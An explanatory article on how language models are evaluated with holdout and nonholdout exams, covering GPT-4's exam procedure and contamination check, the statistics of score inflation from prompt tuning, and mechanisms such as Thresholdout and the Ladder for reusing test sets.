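# Holdout and nonholdout exams in evaluating language models

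## The two exams and how OpenAI used them for GPT-4

Developers often test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on exams written for people, such as school tests, university admission tests, and licensing exams for doctors and lawyers. One careful approach uses two comparable exams. The evaluators use the nonholdout exam to refine how they give the test, checking the score after each change. They keep the holdout exam unseen until the method is final, then run it once and publish that score. Elsewhere in machine learning, the equivalents are called the development (or validation) set and the test set.

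If the first exam has forty questions, an evaluator who keeps changing the instructions until the score goes up will end up with instructions that suit those forty questions, partly by luck. The score will then overestimate how well the model would do on forty new questions. The second exam gives a fairer estimate because the evaluator didn't use it to adjust the instructions.

A well-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which uses the words "holdout" and "nonholdout" in Appendix A. Its scores are now outdated. GPT-4 got 163 on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which put it around the 88th percentile of human test-takers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a model that answered all 77 questions of an official LSAT correctly. The procedure is still worth studying because it is short and concrete, and the gaps in OpenAI's account of it are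 also instructive.

### How a model takes an exam

A language model takes in text and produces text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can't fill in bubbles on an answer sheet, so the evaluator turns each question into a piece of text, called the prompt. A program sends the prompt to the model, looks for an answer letter in the response and compares it with the key. Someone then converts the number of right answers to the exam's own scale.

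Each of those steps involves a choice. The prompt may mention that the question comes from a bar exam. It may show the model several solved questions before the one it must answer (a few-shot prompt) or none (a zero-shot prompt). The evaluator may let the model write out its reasoning first or require the letter immediately. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the sampled text is. Near zero, the software nearly always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. The evaluator also needs a rule for which letter counts if the reply mentions more than one. Together, these choices make up the method, which is everything the evaluator decides apart from the model itself.

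The method can be worth a good many points. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* compares two ways of putting the same multiple-choice bar questions to GPT-4. With a bare request to answer the question, the model got 70.9% right. With a prompt that named the exam, laid out the format and included solved sample questions with explanations, it got 79.5%. On the exam's scale that is roughly 150 against 164, or the 70th against the 95th percentile of people who sit the exam in July. The model did not change between the two conditions, and neither did the questions. (The better prompt also reused the settings that had scored highest on these very questions in an earlier round, so a little of the gap may itself be the kind of luck that a holdout exam is meant to remove.)

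The same study tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference. Above that range, scores can drop sharply, at least for small models. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran thirteen open models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3. Six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

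The rule for extracting the answer letter from a model's reply can affect the score more than anything else. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, discovered this through a defect in their own software. They had asked five small open models to reason step by step through four-option science questions, and their scoring rule accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. The models averaged 14% under that rule, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The average was 76% when they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and 81% when they had each model add a single letter after its own reasoning.

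Newer models are less sensitive to wording. Ku tested eight reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, on LSAT questions in three forms: a bare question, an elaborate instruction to act as an expert LSAT instructor, and an order to reply with one letter only. On 1,037 older questions, GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each varied by no more than two points across the three forms, partly because both models got about 98% right under all of them, which left little room for variation. Evaluators could still change the models' scores by switching off deliberation, which lowered them by roughly 3 to 8 points.

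### The multiple-choice sections

OpenAI took its exams from recent, publicly available official papers and from practice exams in commercial study books from 2022 and 2023. For each multiple-choice section it obtained a nonholdout exam and a holdout exam, though a few exams had no partner. OpenAI "iterated" on its method with the nonholdout exam, meaning that its staff changed the method after seeing the score and then scored again. It then ran each holdout exam once and took the result as final, except for two that it reran after fixing a bug.

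"Once" must mean once per model, because the tables give separate scores on the same exam for GPT-4 with and without the ability to read images, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and the base GPT-4 before the final training that made it follow instructions.

The appendix includes the whole prompt for one exam, AP Art History. (AP exams are college-level exams that American high-school students take.) The prompt starts with five solved problems, each with a question, four options marked A to D, a paragraph of explanation, and a closing sentence in a fixed form that gives the letter of the answer. The explanations, which OpenAI calls "gold standard", give reasons for the right option and usually against the other three. The sixth problem is the real exam question, with a blank where the explanation should be. The model's task is to continue the document in the same style.

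The model first writes its explanation at temperature 0.3, in a single attempt of at most 512 tokens, and the software cuts it off at the phrase that introduces the answer. In the printed template, the software then adds that phrase and an opening bracket, and the model fills in the letter at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable one. For most exams, however, OpenAI read the letter directly from the explanation. It traced this discrepancy to mismatched code and thought it was harmless.

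The solved problems show what a good explanation looks like and fix the form of the answer so that a program can find it. *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams (2023)* reports that without solved problems, the models tended to vary the format of the letter from one reply to the next. Later results also support OpenAI's second step. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried five rules for extracting answers from the output of open reasoning models. The choice of rule changed the scores and even which model scored highest. Under one strict rule, a model with 8 billion parameters beat its relative with 32 billion. They then tried a method close to OpenAI's template, giving each model its own reasoning followed by the word "Answer:" and taking what came next. This method beat the best hand-written rule by 1.2 to 5 points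 for every model and put the three sizes of the Qwen3 family back in the expected order.

The method had several adjustable parts: the number and choice of solved problems, the length of the explanation, the temperature, and the way of getting the answer letter. An evaluator could honestly improve each of these by watching the nonholdout score, but could also accidentally fit them to the quirks of one exam.

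### Why the written answers had no second exam

Many of the exams also have free-response questions, where the candidate writes an essay or works out a solution. For these, OpenAI gave the model the question as a plain request and took one answer at temperature 0.6. People with relevant expertise had to grade the answers, which was too slow to repeat for every new version of a prompt. OpenAI therefore did not iterate on the prompt or the temperature, and it describes 0.6 as a best guess.

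For formal essays, the prompt included one high-scoring sample essay from the GRE, the American graduate admission test, because the model's replies might otherwise have been too terse. One or two outside contractors with experience grading such essays marked the model's work. OpenAI marked the remaining written answers according to the official rubrics.

This exception is sound because nobody changed anything after seeing a score. An exam that evaluators run once, with a method they chose beforehand, already serves as a holdout exam, so a second one would add little. OpenAI gave up the chance to find a better prompt, so the written scores may understate what GPT-4 could have done. Using a single answer sampled at temperature 0.6 also makes the scores depend partly on chance, especially on an AP exam with only two to seven written questions.

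The overall score on an AP exam combines a multiple-choice result from a tuned method with a written result from an untuned one. The two results also come from different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran the written questions on a version from February 23, 2023, and the multiple-choice questions on one from March 1.

### Fitting the method and contaminating the model

A holdout exam protects against the evaluator fitting the method to the questions, but not against contamination, a separate problem that is often confused with it. Contamination means that exam questions or their answers were in the model's training text. A contaminated model may recall an answer that a human candidate would have to work out.

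Contamination can be dramatic. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay from 2023 by Narayanan and Kapoor, recounts a test on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Its training data ended, for the most part, in September 2021. (OpenAI's own Codeforces score came from recent contests, so it escaped this problem, and it was very low.)

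The two faults need separate remedies. Suppose both exams of a pair come from the same popular practice book, and the full text of the book is in the training data. Even if the evaluators tune only on the first exam and run the second once, both scores will be too high by about the same amount, so they will agree. No model can have learned from an exam that a teacher writes this morning, but an evaluator who tries thirty prompts on it this afternoon and publishes the best score has still fitted the method to the questions.

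The first fault depends on what the evaluators have seen, and the second on what the model's training data contained. The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to use an exam newer than that data. The Brazilian study used the national admission exam of November 2022 for this reason, and Ku used an LSAT from April 2025, later than the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. A new exam can also serve as a holdout exam, as long as nobody tunes on it. OpenAI mostly used published material, so it had to check for contamination afterwards.

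### OpenAI's check for contamination

The check in the appendix is a text search. OpenAI stripped everything but letters and digits from the exam questions and the training data, then randomly picked three 50-character stretches from each question. If any of the three appeared in a training document, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI then calculated a second score for each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

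The table gives a few of the results for GPT-4 with image input.

| Exam | Share of questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 | 700 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 | 163 |
| AP World History | 47% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | none | 2 |
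| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | none | 4 |

The lower-score rule is a good practice. It lowered GPT-4's SAT Math score by ten points and kept OpenAI from reporting the higher 169 on the LSAT. On AP World History, it lowered the score of the version without image input from 5 to 4. But the rule couldn't be applied where it would matter most. On GRE Writing and the two AP English exams, the search flagged so much that OpenAI couldn't compute a second score, so it reported the full score. Those scores were mediocre, so OpenAI gained little from this.

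OpenAI concludes that contamination had very little effect overall, because removing the flagged questions changed the scores only slightly and raised them about as often as it lowered them. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the 39 flagged questions right and 84% of the 61 others, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorized the flagged ones. The flagged questions may have been harder.

But the comparison depends on the search flagging the right questions. If it misses many contaminated ones, they are counted as clean, and the two groups will look alike however much the model has memorized. OpenAI acknowledges that the search can miss a match because of a small difference in wording, and can flag questions that are not contaminated. It did not search the much smaller set of data from the final stage of training. Narayanan and Kapoor call the method "brittle" and argue that it would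 miss a question with the names and numbers changed. They are right about short or thoroughly reworded questions, but the claim is a bit too strong for long ones, where one of the three samples may well contain none of the changes.

Later work supports their general point. *SoftMatcha 2 (2026)* introduces a search tool for very large text collections that also finds near matches, and identifies two kinds of leak that exact matching misses: reworded questions and questions with different numbers, such as a sum about Alice's 8 pens that reappears with 5. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization (2026)* searched the training data of Olmo, an open model, for test questions duplicated in meaning. Every dataset it examined contained such duplicates for a common set of Python exercises. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, still use exact matching.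 They search their training data for short identical runs of text, and state that paraphrased or translated questions will get through.

### Missing from the report

Nonholdout scores would be the most useful figures for judging whether the two-exam procedure worked. If GPT-4 had scored 80% on the exam used for tuning and 79% on the holdout exam, there would be little to worry about. A drop from 80% to 68% would be more worrying, although the holdout exam might just have been harder. OpenAI doesn't report such pairs of scores. The main results table gives only final scores, and there is no column for nonholdout exams in the two contamination tables or in the table that compares GPT-4 before and after its last stage of training.

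The closest comparison is a single line about HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The base GPT-4 scored 95.6% on the validation set and 95.3% on a test set that people outside OpenAI keep secret. The similar scores are somewhat reassuring, but HellaSwag is not one of the exams, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it tuned on the validation questions, if at all.

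OpenAI also doesn't report how many times its staff "iterated", the word used in Appendix A, so they may have compared three prompts or three hundred. It is also unclear whether they chose one method for all the exams or adjusted it for each. The main text refers to a validation set of exams, which suggests pooling, while the appendix refers to pairs. This matters because a method that has to work on two dozen exams at once has far less room to fit the oddities of any one of them.

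Outsiders could not fill these gaps. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam (2023)* points out that the results were hard to replicate because the exam questions were not available. OpenAI also withheld the details of its training data, so nobody else could repeat the contamination search.

GPT-4's most famous score, on the bar exam, seems to have been produced differently. Outside collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX center ran the exam, and OpenAI describes no nonholdout exam for it. According to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, the collaborators tried two prompts at three temperatures, three times each, on the same multiple-choice questions. The reported percentile, about the 90th, looks inflated for an unrelated reason. It seems to rest on a February sitting with many people who had failed in July, and the estimate falls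 to about the 62nd percentile against first-time candidates. The collaborators had published their protocol and data, and a replication with their two prompts found a multiple-choice accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally.

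## Why choosing the best method on one exam inflates its score

An exam score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the exam. Call a method's true accuracy the share of questions the model would get right with that method over an endless supply of comparable questions. A real exam is a small sample from that supply, so:

observed score = true accuracy + an error peculiar to that exam

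If the evaluators chose the method before seeing the exam, the error averages to zero over many possible exams. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) split accuracy the same way in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* and call the second term accidental dataset bias.

Suppose the evaluators try several prompts on one exam and keep the one with the highest score. A prompt can score highest because its true accuracy is high, because its error is favorable, or both. If all the prompts have the same true accuracy, the winner is the one with the most favorable error. On a new exam, the winner has the same true accuracy but a new error, so we should expect its score to fall.

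*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where analysts rank options by estimated value and pick the top one. In its example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the estimate for the selected option is too high on average.

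Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply the related term "winner's curse" to prompt tuning. They separate the question of which candidate did best on the questions used for the search from the question of how well the result of such a search should do on new questions. Published scores tend to blur the two, which have the same answer only if there was no search.

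### Luck, quirks and hints

The simplest source of inflation is chance in the model's output. Above temperature 0, the same prompt can score 44 out of 60 in one run and 47 in the next, so reporting the best of ten runs raises the score without changing the method. Small changes in wording have a similar effect, since they switch a few borderline answers between right and wrong without making the prompt better in general.

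Other gains are repeatable but don't carry over to new questions. Suppose C is the right answer unusually often on the nonholdout exam, and one prompt happens to make the model favor C when it is unsure. That prompt will score well on this exam every time, so finding the problem requires new questions rather than reruns. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, calls such patterns "idiosyncrasies". They come from the random drawing of the sample and vanish in a new sample.

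Hints raise the score on the first try, without any selection among candidates. For example, the evaluator reads the model's mistakes, sees that it confused two architectural styles, and adds a sentence to the prompt explaining the difference. Or the evaluator turns a missed question into one of the solved examples. If the model missed 15 questions out of 60, an evaluator could even write all 15 answers into the prompt and get 100%.

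Programs that improve prompts automatically also work from mistakes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four questions it had failed, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. In the first runs, the failed questions came from the same set used to choose which version to keep. Using a larger set therefore changed both the noise in the scores and the information available to the model, which was one reason for a second, pre-registered study.

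Evaluators also find real faults by reading a model's mistakes. If replies keep hitting the length limit before the model states an answer, raising the limit will help on any exam. Raising the limit and adding the hint about architecture both increase the nonholdout score, so that score can't be used to distinguish them. The longer limit also helps on the holdout exam, but the hint helps there only if the same confusion comes up again.

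### A worked example

If a model's true accuracy is 75% with every prompt being tested, its score on a 60-question exam has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60), or about 5.6 percentage points. A score of 70% or 80% would not be unusual.

The evaluator tries ten of these equally good prompts. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 8.6 points, above the true accuracy. The evaluator should therefore expect to report almost 84% for a prompt whose true accuracy is 75%.

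Independence is unrealistic, however, because the same model answers the same questions each time, and a question it gets wrong under one prompt it will usually get wrong under the others. Each prompt's error can be split into a part that all ten share and a part of its own. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the shared part accounts for 80% of the variance. It moves all ten scores up or down together and averages zero, so it neither affects which prompt wins nor adds to the expected inflation. The inflation comes from the remaining 20% of the variance, which is specific to each prompt. The standard deviation of this part is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, times the full standard error, so the expected inflation falls to 3.8 points.

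The same calculation for a longer exam and for more prompts gives these figures, all in percentage points:

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10, independent errors | Best of 10, correlation 0.8 | Best of 100, independent errors | Best of 100, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

Trying 100 prompts instead of 10 raises the inflation by only about 63%, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.54 standard errors for 10 to 2.51 for 100. Going from 60 questions to 200 cuts the inflation by 45%.

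Evaluators can estimate the correlation from their own logs by counting the questions answered correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. At 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that two prompts differ in this way on 7.5% of the questions, or four or five out of 60. In general, the expected inflation is the expected maximum times the square root of d/(2n), where d is the share of questions on which two prompts differ and n is the number of questions. The variances that Hu and Tang report for rewritten instructions correspond to differences on roughly 3% to 20% of questions, which would inflate the score of the best of ten prompts on 60 questions by 2.4 to 6.3 points.

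These figures rest on several assumptions:

- All the prompts are equally good.
- Nobody wrote them with knowledge of the questions, so hints are excluded.
- The questions are independent draws from one supply. Questions that share a reading passage are not, and they make the standard error larger.
- The errors follow a normal curve. This is slightly off for short exams, since nobody can score above 100%. An exact calculation with whole questions gives 8.3 points instead of 8.6 for ten independent prompts, and 13.1 instead of 14.0 for a hundred.

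GPT-4 got about 76 of 100 questions right on the LSAT holdout exam, so its score had a standard error of about 4.3 points. If OpenAI had tried ten equally good prompts on that exam and kept the best score, the expected inflation would have been about 6.6 points if the errors in the prompts' scores were independent, or 2.9 if they had a correlation of 0.8. OpenAI avoided this inflation by running the exam only once, but the score was still subject to ordinary chance error.

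### When some prompts really are better

The assumption that the prompts are equally good is pessimistic. If their true accuracies differ a lot, the best prompt tends to win on merit, and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in their simulations, retains the conclusion that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

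Hu and Tang's model puts a number on it. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the part of the error that each candidate has to itself. Then the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real, and should reappear on new questions, is

s² / (s² + e²)

In the example with 60 questions and a correlation of 0.8, e is 2.5 points. Suppose the ten prompts' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The winner will on average score 5.4 points above the mean of the ten. Half of that lead, 2.7 points, is real and should remain on the holdout exam, while the other half should disappear. With 200 questions, the expected lead is smaller, at 4.4 points, but 3.4 of them are real, so the winner's score is less inflated and the chosen prompt is better on average.

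Evaluators often test one change at a time and keep it if the score goes up. This is also a form of selection, so it inflates the score even though the evaluator never chooses among many candidates at once. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that truly lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference. It has about a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the measurement is too favorable by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the evaluator records a gain of about half a standard error when accuracy has actually fallen by a whole one. Harmful changes were common in Hu and Tang's runs, where most rewrites after the first one made the models worse.

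A lucky score also affects later comparisons when the evaluator keeps using the same questions. Each new prompt has to beat the old one's lucky score, so a prompt that is really two points better may lose to one that was three points lucky. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Their data are consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

### Why reuse breaks the usual error bounds

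The calculations so far mostly assume a fixed list of prompts. In adaptive reuse, each attempt depends on earlier scores, so the standard guarantees no longer hold.

The usual guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of independent quantities. For a method fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n questions misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For k fixed methods, the chance that any score misses by that much is at most k times that bound. Because the bound shrinks exponentially with n, the number of questions needed grows only logarithmically with k. By this bound, about 740 questions are enough to be 95% sure that one method's score is within 5 points of its true accuracy, and about 2,120 are enough for a thousand methods at once.

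Now suppose the evaluator writes the seventh prompt after seeing how the first six scored. If the exam had contained other questions, the six scores would have been different, and so would the seventh prompt. The prompt therefore depends on the questions used to test it, and its errors on them are no longer independent. Multiplying by the number of prompts the evaluator actually tried doesn't fix this, because a valid bound has to cover every prompt the evaluator might have written after seeing other scores. Dwork and colleagues call this range of possible prompts the "garden of forking paths", a term they take from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

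Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses the scores of earlier submissions to inflate the score of a later one. On a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a hidden key, the attacker hands in 1,000 random answer sheets and learns the score of each. About half will score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those, takes a majority vote among them on every question, and hands in the result. The best of the random sheets should score about 52.6%. The majority sheet, the only one that depended on earlier scores, should get about 61%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The error from picking the best of k fixed submissions grows with the square root of log k, while this attack makes it grow with the square root of k.

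The mistake can also look like good practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were coin flips, so no predictor could be right more than half the time. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout data. A predictor that combined 500 of these attributes scored above 63% on the same holdout data. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the attributes and to run the final test.

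A holdout exam that evaluators run only once avoids this inflation. Nobody has seen its scores when the method is chosen, so the choice can't depend on them, and the bound for a single fixed method applies. The exam can't serve as a holdout again after that run, so researchers have looked for ways to get more use from each one.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' answer is to put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst can do anything with the training set, which here plays the part of the nonholdout exam, but can reach the holdout set only through the program. In terms of exams, it works as follows:

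1. The evaluator submits a method, and the program computes its score on both exams.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, for example 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the nonholdout score, which the evaluator already knew. All the evaluator learns about the holdout exam is that the two scores are close.
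4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout score with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Here the questions take the place of the people. If swapping one question hardly changes the probability of any answer the evaluator might receive, the evaluator can't learn enough about individual questions to fit a method to them. The proof allows the number of queries to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as comparatively few of them reveal overfitting and so use up the budget.

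In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good predictor.

Exams have too few questions for the theorem's guarantee to apply. With the constants in the theorem, 100 queries at a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence would require about 5.5 million holdout questions, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings but still had 10,000 holdout examples, while a licensing exam has a few hundred questions at most. Evaluators can still use the method's principle that a holdout exam stays useful for longer if people learn less from each look at it.

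### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt studied a narrower problem, the public leaderboards of machine-learning contests. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, scores each entry on part of the test data and shows the result at once. Teams then use that score to adjust their next entries. Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every entry, only for the best one so far.

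Their mechanism, the Ladder, uses a fixed step size, say 5 points. It compares each new entry's score with the best published score. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again. The team learns that its entry was not a clear improvement, but can't tell whether it scored four points higher or ten points lower.

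With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, no matter how many entries arrive. A short message can therefore record all the feedback by listing when the score rose and to what. This limits how many different entries the feedback could have led a team to write, so Hoeffding's bound can cover all of them. The guaranteed maximum error grows with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of entries, instead of the square root of k. But it shrinks more slowly as the test gets longer, with the cube root of the number of questions.

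Nobody knows the right step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt give a version that sets it from the data. A new entry must beat the current best by more than one standard error of the question-by-question difference between the two. On a 60-question exam where the two differ on about 7.5% of the questions, the new entry would need about three more correct answers. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because adaptive choices undermine its statistics too. This version withstood the majority-vote attack in their simulations. On 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

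Blum and Hardt also use the Ladder to explain why reuse often does less harm than theory allows. Developers who react only when a new version is clearly better than the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

### Benchmarks that report many scores

That explanation holds only if there is a single score. Language model benchmarks now often report separate scores for several tasks, and users care about different tasks. Suppose that on two tasks, one model scores 90 and 10, a second scores 60 and 60, and a third scores 10 and 90. The first is best for someone who needs only the first task, the second for someone who weighs both equally, and the third for someone who needs only the second task. Each model therefore sets a record for some users, and each record reveals information about the hidden questions.

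Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how large a test must be when developers can adapt to its feedback. In their setting, developers submit k models one after another and may use earlier feedback to design each one. Users may ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria, and the benchmark must answer every query accurately. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with log k, as it would if nobody adapted to the feedback. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with the square root of k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two regimes, it rises exponentially with the number of criteria.

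Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies the square root of k by about 32. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so the organizers of a benchmark with seven tasks can't use it to work out which regime they are in. It is also a worst-case result, for the most difficult possible sequence of submissions. Publishing only the winner's name does not remove the problem. Restricting the comparisons does help. If users can only rank models on one criterion at a time, it takes on the order of k criteria, instead of log k, to reach the bad regime.

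Allouah and Duchi also propose a remedy, the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a new model's task scores only if they beat the earlier ones by a margin under at least one permitted weighting of the tasks, and it adds noise to the scores it keeps.

To test whether the weakness occurs in practice, they attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions into a small part for planning the attack, a reused part that gave feedback, and a held-out part that they opened only at the end. They picked two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of routers, which send each question to one model or the other by a random rule and so have no skill in choosing. They then combined the rules of the routers that had done well on the reused questions into a final router by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt did with random answer sheets.

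They ran the attack with two fairly restrictive kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new record for the whole benchmark. With task feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all the tasks, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table shows the results over 250 random splits of the questions. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

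| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Gap, task feedback | Gap, overall feedback | False winners, task feedback | False winners, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |

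No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, the router's average rank was 1.02 on the reused questions and 4.06 on the held-out ones.

HELM Lite also shows most clearly why task feedback is riskier. The real models' best overall score was already so high that the random routers almost never beat it, so the attacker with overall feedback learned practically nothing. With task feedback, the attacker saw the scores of about 13,000 routers in an average trial. But overall feedback still produced false winners in more than half of the trials on the other three benchmarks.

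Requiring a clear margin before releasing anything, as the Ladder does, reduced the problem but did not remove it. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners was 66.8% under task feedback and 8.4% under overall feedback. Larger margins lowered the share further, but they can hide real improvements.

These attacks deliberately collected lucky guesses, whereas ordinary developers are trying to improve the model. A person writing prompts by hand also won't try 32,768 of them, though an automated search might. Allouah and Duchi don't settle how often this weakness affects normal development, but they note that earlier studies of reused benchmarks were mostly reassuring. Fregonara and colleagues found that ordinary tuning did inflate scores, but often by a small amount compared with other sources of noise.

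## How large the inflation has been when measured

Measured inflation ranges from about 0.1 to about 7 percentage points. The smallest figures come from tests with thousands of questions, and the largest from a test with 48. Most exams written for people have fifty to a few hundred questions, and there is little evidence for tests of that size.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation most directly. They tuned the training settings of small models, such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each training step) and the length of training, rather than prompts. Of their five benchmarks, CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST-1D of handwritten digits turned into one-dimensional signals. The other three are language tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean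 the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

Each run of the experiment had four steps:

1. They drew a training set at random from the benchmark's examples and split the leftover examples into two equal halves, a validation set and a test set.
2. They trained 30 versions of the same model, each with randomly drawn settings.
3. They picked the version with the highest validation score and, separately, the version with the highest test score.
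4. They compared the test scores of those two versions.

They did this 30 times for each of eight models on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total. The gap in step 4 is a good estimate of inflation because the two halves are random and equally large. The version picked on the validation set is therefore on average just as good as the version picked on the test set, and the only difference is that the test questions helped to choose the second version.

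The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation across runs of a validation-tuned model's test score.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Average gap | Range over eight models | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
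| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |

These average gaps are between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives for thirty equally good candidates with independent errors. The versions tested differed in quality and got many of the same questions wrong. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the validation set and tuning on the test set led to the same version in 48% of the runs, so using the test set gained nothing in those runs.

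Choosing among versions also inflates scores much less than training on the answers does. When the researchers trained models on the test questions, scores rose to between 99% and 100%. Picking the best of thirty versions raised scores by less than a tenth as much.

They also ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs. The test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned models 86.16%, so the advantage from tuning on the test set disappeared. Picking the best versions on the new photographs instead raised the score on those photographs by about 0.4 points. That gain is more than three times the gap on the original 11,040 photographs, and the standard error is also more than three times as large on the smaller, harder set.

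In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the run-to-run variation. Fregonara and colleagues therefore call the effect small relative to other sources of noise. They are right, but averaging over many runs removes noise, which raises a score as often as it lowers it. Inflation remains because it only raises scores, and an error bar that covers the noise does not account for it.

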